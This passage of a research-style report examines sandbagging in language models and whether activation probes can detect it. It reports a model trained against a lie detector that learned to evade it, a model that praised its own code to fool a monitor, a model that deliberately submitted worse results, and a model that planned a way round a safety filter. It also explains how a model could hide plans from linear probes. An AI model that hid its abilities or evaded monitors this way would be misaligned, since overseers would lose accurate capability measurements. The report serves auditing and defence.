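They also trained small adjustments to the same heads on correct answers. The table compares accuracy after different attempts to restore performance. The first two models were told to sandbag on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and the third was password-locked.

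| Method | Mistral-24B, prompted | Qwen3-32B, prompted | Mistral, password-locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24% | 27% | Not given |
| Starting the reply with a promise to answer correctly | 31% | 68% | 50% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 16% | 73% | 51% |
| Noise in the weights | 33% | 56% | 16% |
| Switching off selected heads | 53% | 65% | Not given |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 68% | 64% | 18% |
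| Training the selected heads | 71% | 70% | 52% |

Switching off randomly chosen heads left Mistral at 22% and Qwen at 27%, so the choice of heads mattered. Switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models answered honestly.

Prompting was as unpredictable here as in the auditing game. Five worked examples helped Qwen more than any other method in the table but made Mistral worse. Unlike in the game, full fine-tuning did badly on the password-locked model. The prompted models received only four demonstrations, and Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about how to solve a problem. Greenblatt and colleagues had also needed a few hundred examples to restore performance on this kind of test.

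Finding the right heads requires a contrast between honest and sandbagging behaviour, which an auditor may not have. For the password-locked models, the researchers used a reply that began with a promise to answer correctly as a stand-in for honest behaviour. That prompt alone restored about as much accuracy as training the heads did (50% compared with 52%). The method might have little contrast to use in a model like Cedar, which barely responded to prompting.

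Some locks are also designed to resist changes to a model's internals. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 sandbagging models, including a type in which the lock is spread over many layers so that no change along one direction in a single layer can undo it. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two Mistral models with a related kind of lock. Adding noise restored almost nothing in either model. Training the selected heads brought one model to 57% and the other to 39%, while full fine-tuning brought them to 58% and 29%.

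## Whether models can learn to hide from probes

The red team in the auditing game gave its models odd habits to confuse probes, but almost nobody else had tried to defeat the probes described so far. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors adversarially, and they say strong claims about reliability may require games in which one team trains models against the detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues also did not include a model trained to evade their probes in their main tests.

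An obfuscated representation is an internal state that supports a behaviour without triggering the probe meant to detect it. A sandbagging model with such a representation would still encode its plan to fail, but in a form the probe scores as harmless.

A probe may give a sandbagging model a low score for reasons other than obfuscation. The probe may be badly trained. Kumar's probes, for example, failed on answers in unfamiliar styles, although the models had not been under any pressure to hide. Or the model may have come to believe what it says, such as that it is bad at maths, in which case a deception probe would be right to give it a low score. To argue for obfuscation, an auditor would need evidence that the probe can normally detect sandbagging and that the model still has the plan or belief behind it.

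### Why hiding is possible in principle

A linear probe measures an activation along one direction and ignores everything else. Take the toy probe with weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3), which gives the activation (1.0, 0.2, −0.4, 0.5) a weighted sum of 0.81. Adding d = (0.5, 0.8, 0, 0) changes the activation a good deal, but

w·d = (0.8 × 0.5) − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0

The sum is still 0.81, so the probe's score doesn't change, but later layers of the model can use the difference. If an activation has *n* entries, there are *n* − 1 independent directions that don't change a given linear probe's score. Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 entries per token, so it has 5,375 such directions. A model could in principle represent its plan to fail along one of them.

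Moving the plan is harder than this arithmetic suggests, because the later layers that act on it would have to change too. Some of the signal might also remain in its original place. When Kumar limited probes to the one direction along which activations varied most, their AUROCs were only 0.61 to 0.80, but with five such directions they reached 0.91 to 0.99. A linear probe on all the entries also uses a single direction, and Kumar's were almost perfect on answers in the original style, so Kumar's conclusion that deception has no single direction goes too far. But the improvement with five directions does suggest that the signal is spread out, in which case weakening part of it could defeat an old probe while a new one could still detect the rest.

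### A developer who wants to fool auditors

A company that wants its model to pass an audit has the model's weights and plenty of computing power, and may know which probes the auditor will use. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers trained models to evade activation probes, including probes not used in the training. This is evidence that a determined developer could do the same, but not that any developer has. It also means an auditor can't rely on keeping the probes secret.

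### Training with a lie detector

A well-meaning developer can create the same problem by using a probe to decide which answers to reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies when this makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to lie without the probe detecting it.

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. They assumed that most reviewers would prefer the deceptive answer if they didn't notice the lie. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the data and used it to flag lies in the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie the probe missed scored 2, and a lie it caught scored −1.

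Suppose a model always lied, with no idea which lies the probe would catch. If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, the average reward is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Indiscriminate lying earns more on average than the 1 point for honesty only if the probe catches less than a third of lies. At a catch rate of 70%, it would earn −0.1 points. Yet with one training method, GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended up lying in over 85% of its answers when the probe caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of the lies in the training data. After training, the probe missed nearly all of the model's lies, so the model had evidently learned which lies the probe would miss.

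Whether training produced honesty or evasion depended on three things:

- *The probe's catch rate.* With a rate above about 90%, GRPO usually produced honest models.
- *How much the model explored.* In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their rewards, so it can stumble on lies that pass. Another method, DPO, learns from fixed pairs of answers. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates.
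- *How far the model could move from an honest starting point.* Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's answers become less like those of a reference model. At a catch rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. At about 90%, it made much less difference.

Even the evasive models remained partly detectable. One of them, trained with a probe that caught 57% of lies, lied in 93% of sampled answers. Almost all of these lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies, with more false alarms.

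These models did not have obfuscated representations in the strict sense, or at least the experiment could not show that they did. The probe always read the activations of the original model as it processed the trained model's answers, so the trained model could lower the probe's score only by changing what it wrote. Auditors could also run their probe on a frozen copy, which would prevent a model from evading the probe by changing its own representations. But this would help little with sandbagging, because a frozen, honest copy that reads a wrong answer has no access to the other model's reason for giving that answer.

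The lies were also simpler than sandbagging because each contradicted something in the prompt. Cundy and Gleave tested models of up to eight billion parameters and saw no clear trend with size. They expect probes to be more accurate on larger models, but they expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies the probes miss. Leading developers have been weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which would make evasion more likely.

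### Monitors kept out of training

Cundy and Gleave advise developers who train with a lie detector to keep other monitors out of training and use them to check for evasion. This works only if those monitors stay reliable after the training. An experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, suggests that training against one monitor sometimes makes others less reliable.

The researchers gave the model programming problems that it could pass by hard-coding the answer to a single test. During training, they penalised it whenever one monitor flagged its work as suspicious, and they tracked how other monitors performed. Some monitors were AI models that read the text, and others were probes.

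A monitor can fail in two ways here. The model *evades* it if cheating comes to look less suspicious. The monitor *degrades* if it becomes worse at separating cheating from honest work, which the researchers measured as

d′ = (mean score for cheating − mean score for honest work) / standard deviation

Suppose cheating scored 0.9 on average and honest work 0.5 before training, and they score 0.5 and 0.1 after it, with the same spread. A threshold of 0.7 now misses the cheating, but d′ hasn't changed, so a threshold of 0.3 would work. Evasion seemed to affect monitors kept out of training more than degradation did, so resetting their thresholds could restore much of their usefulness.

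Training against a weak text monitor made cheating look slightly less suspicious to the probes. Training against a probe seemed to degrade the text monitors, though the estimates were very uncertain. A strong text monitor was hard to fool, and training against it improved most of the other monitors. In one run against a weak monitor, the model learned to praise its own code hundreds of times, and the weak monitor accepted this. A strong monitor kept out of training rated honest code as more suspicious than before, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes could no longer distinguish honest code from cheating at all. They also read the text, through a frozen copy of the model, so a change in the model's writing was enough to break them.

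The experiment tested only one small model and one kind of cheating, so an auditor can't use it to predict how much a particular monitor will weaken. But it does mean that even a developer who kept a probe out of training has to show that the probe works.

### Side effects of ordinary training

A probe can stop working even if training doesn't reward evasion. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small models to detect harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and requests the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in various ways and retested the original probes.

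Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little damage to the probes. Depending on the method, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about 14% it ended up below 0.70. Across all the updates, 57% of private-information probes had a large drop, compared with 8% of refusal probes, even though some of the fine-tuning was specifically about refusals.

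The information had usually moved rather than disappeared, since new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a way to repair the old probes without labels, which is to run the old and updated models on the same ordinary prompts, fit a map from the updated model's activations to the old model's, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 damaged probes that Duan tried it on.

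Changing what the probe reads may prevent some of the damage. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) replaces an activation's raw entries with its angles to the activations of several hundred reference examples. Probes trained on these angles held up better after model updates than standard probes. Even when moved to a different model, they kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC's margin above chance, so a probe at 0.90 would typically stay at 0.84 or higher.

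Neither study tested a deception or sandbagging probe, but an auditor who sees a probe fail after fine-tuning should still suspect ordinary drift before concealment. Duan's repair might not work against concealment, because a model that hides something only during tests could look normal on the ordinary prompts used to fit the map.

### Models' control of their own activations

To hide from a probe on its own initiative, a model would need some ability to sense or adjust its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can sense them, by inserting a concept into a model's activations and asking the model about its internal state. The answers were accurate in some circumstances, although models can also make up claims about their own thoughts.

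In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can adjust their own activations. They told 25 open models to copy out an unrelated sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a concept such as bread. To find the direction for bread, they took the activation for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for unrelated words. They then measured how strongly the activations pointed in that direction as the model copied the sentence.

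Every model could strengthen the concept's signal on request, and nearly all could vary its strength on a scale from one to four. When told not to think about bread, most reduced the signal to about its level when nobody mentioned bread. On nine models, linear probes set to a 1% false-positive rate caught only 5% to 21% of these cases. On most of the nine, they caught nearly all the cases where the model was told to think about the concept. Three other methods of reading activations also mostly missed the suppressed concept.

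Kowalski and colleagues describe this as evading the monitors, but the low score may have been correct, because the model could copy the sentence without thinking about bread. A sandbagging model would have to act on its plan to fail while hiding it from the probe, which this experiment did not test. Anyone reading the transcript could also see the instruction to suppress the thought.

The models' control was coarse, since none could confine a concept to a chosen layer and their timing was imprecise. Control didn't increase with model size, and within most families newer models had less of it. But it did increase during the training of two Olmo models, though no stage of training targeted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training and about 0.4 at the end.

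Baldelli and colleagues gave models more help by showing them a score computed from their activations after every turn and asking them to raise or lower it. When the models could write their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its score by 24 points, on a scale where most ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. Other capable models could move Gemma's score about as much by writing the sentences for it. Gemma had apparently learned which sentences raise or lower the score, and it could do that without access to its own activations.

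The researchers then made each model repeat a fixed sentence, so that it could change the score only by processing the sentence differently. Scores also drift as a conversation gets longer, so they compared each session with others that displayed random scores:

control = (change when told to raise the score) − (change when told to lower it)

Each change is measured relative to the sessions with random scores. Seven of the ten models showed no control. The changes for the other three were 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points.

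In the test closest to an audit, eight models repeated sentences that a probe had flagged, such as deceptive answers, and tried to change the probe's score. None learned to lower it, though one could raise it slightly. Telling the models what the probe detected and suggesting a mental strategy did not help, and letting them reason first had no lasting effect.

These conditions were easier than those a sandbagging model would face, since an auditor would not show it the probe's score after every answer. The result is good evidence that open models of 9 to 32 billion parameters can't yet hide from a probe just by trying. Baldelli and colleagues don't rule out that larger models could. The models in their experiments and in those of Kowalski and colleagues were following instructions, so neither set of experiments is evidence that a model would try this on its own.

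### How auditors can respond

The simplest precaution is to keep probes out of training. This removes the pressure that Cundy and Gleave studied, but developers would also have to avoid indirect uses. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human reviewers a probe-based "deception alarm" while they rate answers amounts to training with the probe. Discarding training runs until one produces a model with a low probe score, then releasing that model, would have a similar effect. It would favour both honest models and models that the probe can't read. An outside auditor would also have to trust that the developer had followed the rule.

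A developer can hold some probes out of training and use them to check the result, as long as it remeasures their accuracy and resets their thresholds. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, monitors tended to weaken gradually, so checking several times during training would give earlier warning than checking once at the end. But if the developer changed the training each time a score looked bad, the held-out probes would gradually become part of training.

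Retraining probes after each stage of training deals well with ordinary drift but is less useful against lies a model has been trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for each of their model organisms, so outdated probes can't explain why detection was so much worse on trained lies than on prompted ones. They trained the new probes on prompted lies, and the model may have represented these differently from the lies it had learned to tell. According to Kumar, no one has tested whether a new probe can recover the signal after a model has been trained against an old one.

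Using several kinds of check helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two detectors each miss 20% of lies, both will miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if the same lies fool both. Different ways of reading activations may well fail together, as they did on Kowalski and colleagues' suppressed concepts, and activation oracles miss some things too. Kowalski and colleagues suggest reading layers where models have little control, which would mean earlier ones. However, Kumar's probes already recognised the deceptive prompt in the first fifth of the layers, so an early probe may be better at detecting instructions than intentions.

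Fine-tuning on correct answers is a more independent check because it measures what a model can do without reading its activations, though it raised false alarms in the auditing game. If a model hid its plan to sandbag from every probe, a jump in its score after training could still reveal the hidden ability.

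## How much a probe result should change an auditor's mind

Published detection rates start from models or answers whose status is already known, and give the share that a probe flags. An auditor has the opposite problem. The probe has either fired or stayed silent, and the auditor wants to know how likely it is that the model is sandbagging. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, but it needs an estimate from before the test. Let *p* be that estimate, *t* the share of sandbagging models the probe flags, and *f* the share of harmless models it flags. Then

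P(sandbagging, given an alarm) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

P(sandbagging, given silence) = p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose the auditor starts with a 5% probability that the model sandbags. Let *t* be 73.2%, the corrected catch rate that Cooney and colleagues calculated for Apollo Research's probe, and let the false alarm rate *f* be 1%. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 would be sandbagging, and the probe would flag 366 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 9,500 that weren't sandbagging. Of the 461 flagged models, 366 would be sandbagging, so a flag raises the probability from 5% to about 79%. If the probe doesn't flag the model, the probability falls to about 1.4%.

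Soopal and colleagues trained probes on four pairs of models and tested them on a fifth pair. The highest share of harmless models flagged in their five tests was 65.5%. At that rate, the same 366 correct alarms would come with more than 6,200 false ones, and an alarm would raise the probability only to about 5.6%.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting estimates, always with a catch rate of 73.2%.

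| Estimate before the test | Alarm, 1% false alarms | Silence, 1% false alarms | Alarm, 65.5% false alarms | Silence, 65.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 79% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 95% | 6.3% | 22% | 16% |

Nobody has measured how often advanced models sandbag, so auditors must use judgement for their starting estimates, and reasonable auditors will disagree. They can still agree on how much a probe result should change those estimates. An alarm multiplies the odds of sandbagging by *t*/*f*, which is about 73 with the lower false-alarm rate and 1.1 with the higher one. If an audit report gives this ratio, readers can apply it to their own estimates.

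The starting estimate also matters for the strong hope that probes can support confident claims about what a model believes. An auditor who starts with a 5% estimate that the model is sandbagging is already 95% sure that it isn't, before running any probe. An auditor who starts at 20% would still be less than 95% sure after a negative probe result.

### From responses to models

The example treats these percentages as shares of models, but the published figures are shares of responses. The 73.2% refers to deceptive role-playing responses, and the 1% to ordinary chat responses. The 65.5% comes from a probe that flagged 131 of 200 responses from one harmless model. The lowest of the five rates in that experiment was 0%.

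An auditor has to combine many responses to reach a verdict on a model. Accusing the model if any answer sets off the probe would be a poor rule. If each answer had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model that gave 100 answers would have about a 63% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.99^100). Requiring at least five alarms looks much safer, because a harmless model would reach five only about 0.3% of the time if its false alarms were independent.

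Flags on different answers from the same model usually aren't independent. Whatever makes a probe misread one answer, such as a trace of fine-tuning or a habit of using double negatives, is likely to affect the model's other answers too. An auditor who ignored this would multiply the odds by 73 for each flagged answer, and two flags would raise the 5% estimate above 99%. If the same habit caused both flags, the second would add almost no evidence.

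Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If the results for any two answers from the same model have a correlation of ρ, then *n* answers carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 answers are worth about 3.3 independent answers, and so are 1,000. Beyond a certain point, an auditor learns little more by asking the same model more questions.

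Testing the probe on more harmless models would narrow the uncertainty about its false-alarm rate. A probe that raised no alarms on five harmless models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, even if the probe caught every sandbagger, an alarm would raise an auditor's estimate of the probability that a model is sandbagging from 5% to only about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmless models with no alarms.

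Fine-tuning 300 versions of a small model is feasible. Soopal and colleagues needed less than four minutes for each version of their three-billion-parameter model, so 300 would take less than a day on one machine. But those versions would share many of the original model's quirks, and making that many versions of a leading company's largest model would be far more expensive.

### Silence from a model that may be hiding

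The catch rate in the example comes from a model that had no incentive to evade the probe. Suppose half of all sandbagging models never set off the probe, either because their representations are obfuscated or because they don't represent themselves as sandbagging. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an alarm would then raise the 5% estimate to 66%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to 3.3%. If nine in ten never set it off, the estimate would be 28% after an alarm and 4.7% without one.

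A negative result therefore loses its value sooner than a positive one as more sandbaggers become able to hide from the probe. When nearly all of them can hide, a negative result barely changes the auditor's estimate of whether a model is sandbagging. A positive result still makes sandbagging more than five times as likely as it seemed before the test, because the probe's false positive rate has not risen.

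How many sandbagging models can hide depends on what a model would lose if it were caught and how well it understands the test. In the risk report that Kumari describes, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently, and understand how people monitor them better, than researchers believe. If they do understand the monitoring better, Anthropic would be less confident that they cannot exploit gaps in it. Even then, they may be unable to control the activations a probe reads. In the experiments on activation control, models of up to 32 billion parameters could not lower a probe's score on a fixed sentence, even when they saw the score after every attempt.

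Good test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, as with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic gave the model more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine an AI agent), and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

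Anthropic also looked for awareness that the model did not put into words. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can say how much of the improvement in the sandbox would carry over to ordinary use.

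An alarm, by contrast, can be useful even when it is probably false. Suppose that failing to investigate a sandbagging model would be ten times as bad as fine-tuning it on the suspicious test. Fine-tuning would be worthwhile whenever the probability of sandbagging exceeded 10%. A probability of 28% is far too low to accuse a model of deception, but high enough to justify fine-tuning it. Used this way, a probe could fulfill the weak hope of being one useful tool among several.

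### What a credible result needs

These calculations depend mostly on the false-alarm rate, so a credible result needs matched harmless models, preferably of several kinds. Soopal and colleagues trained three probes, each to separate a sandbagging model from its own harmless counterpart. None flagged any of that counterpart's answers. But on a harmless model trained on a different mix of data, the probes flagged 99.5%, 52.5% and 25.5% of answers. Two of them still had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 despite these false alarms.

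The auditor should also fix the threshold, layer and scoring rule before looking at the suspect model's results. Trying four layers on each of five tests gives 20 results, and if each has an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, the probability of at least one is about 18%. Fixing the rule in advance also makes failure easier to recognise, as when Soopal and colleagues' probes missed their pass mark despite respectable AUROCs on new training runs.

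A probe that works on other models may not work on the one under audit. An easy first test, which the blue team used in the auditing game, is to tell the suspect model to do badly and see whether the probe's score rises. A probe should at least pass this test, but passing shows only that it responds to prompted sandbagging in that model, and probes have often missed sandbagging that was trained into a model.

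A test of whether a probe detects sandbagging should use the same prompts as the audit. Soopal and colleagues trained eight models to fail when the prompt contained an audit tag, but the models stopped doing so when the prompt lacked an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer on a final line. A researcher who confirmed the sandbagging with that instruction and tested the probe without it would not learn whether the probe could detect sandbagging.

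Finally, the auditor should look at which tokens raise the probe's score, because a probe can pick up the same kinds of superficial cue as Soopal and colleagues' detector, which read text rather than activations. The detector separated sandbagged from normal answers with an AUROC of 0.978, almost entirely because the words "I think" appeared in 53 of 60 sandbagged answers and no normal ones. When the researchers removed the phrase from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC fell to 0.659. Most of the remaining signal came from length, as sandbagged answers were 51 characters longer on average. Shortening the phrases that introduced the mistakes reduced the AUROC to 0.560, although the model still failed the maths problems. If a probe's highest scores fall on a verbal habit or on the text of the exam question, they are weak evidence of intent.

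### Probes already in use against misuse

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to catch users who ask for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the work behind them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The team included Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, who had argued in 2025 that nobody could yet validate a deception probe. The deployment is consistent with that argument because detecting misuse is easier than detecting deception.

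The main reason is that the evidence is in the prompt. A security expert can read a request and judge whether it asks for an attack, so a developer can collect thousands of labelled examples without knowing anything about the model's beliefs. Some requests are still hard to classify, because people who defend computer systems send requests much like an attacker's. But Kramár and colleagues could choose thresholds on one set of labelled prompts and measure errors on others, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. They also judged only individual requests, so they did not need to combine correlated responses into a verdict on a whole model.

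When a misuse probe's score is inconclusive, a language model can also check the prompt. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the score. Their system accepts the probe's classification if the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and otherwise sends the prompt to a language model. In one test, sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

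An auditor looking for sandbagging could copy this arrangement but would need a different second check, since another model reading the transcript may see only an ordinary mistake. The obvious one is fine-tuning on correct answers. This is much slower and more expensive than reading a prompt, so the auditor could use it on only a small share of tests, and a probe could help choose them.

Even with good labels, Gemini probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where a few harmful words can get lost among thousands of harmless ones. New designs that use the highest-scoring tokens, instead of averaging over all of them, reduced this problem but helped little against attackers who kept adapting their prompts. Those attackers could change only the text they sent, whereas training a model against a probe may also change the model's activations.

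### What developers report

Developers' published safety assessments have relied more on transcripts than on probes to look for sandbagging. For the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. Researchers then reviewed the 20 that scored highest for sandbagging or other worrying behaviour. In four, the model had found a way to cheat but declined to use it on ethical grounds, which sometimes lowered its score. The researchers classified another as possible sandbagging. The model had found the correct answers to a prediction task and could have submitted almost perfect results, but it submitted slightly worse ones because perfection "would look suspicious". Anthropic does not consider this a central case of sandbagging, since the model wanted to hide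 its cheating rather than its ability. The reviewers knew the motive only because the model had written it down.

Anthropic monitored activations while training the model, though not specifically for sandbagging. It used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features linked to concepts such as deception and awareness of being tested. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Another Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Researchers read the most worrying of the rest. This fits the view that an alarm is a reason to look more closely. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that the monitoring revealed, but says it never used the features directly as a training signal.

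One of its investigations shows that an alarm can leave open whether a model believes it is doing something wrong. A safety filter had blocked the model from putting a dangerous setting in a script, and the model planned a way round the block. Features related to secrecy and evasion became active, although the text it was writing mentioned neither. Anthropic then used a second model to describe the same activations in plain language, and the descriptions suggested that the first model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. A sandbagging probe could likewise fire on a model that withholds an answer for reasons it considers proper.

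Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment in its models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because Anthropic's assessments found none. The strength of that argument depends on whether the assessments would have found such misalignment if it existed, just as the value of a negative probe result depends on the probe's catch rate. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

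METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

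METR's agreement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. Those capabilities therefore need to be measured accurately, which sandbagging would prevent. Anthropic had already acknowledged this problem in the Mythos Preview system card, when discussing its tests of whether the model could act without being noticed. It had not fine-tuned the model on those tasks, so it could not rule out that the model had scored low on purpose.
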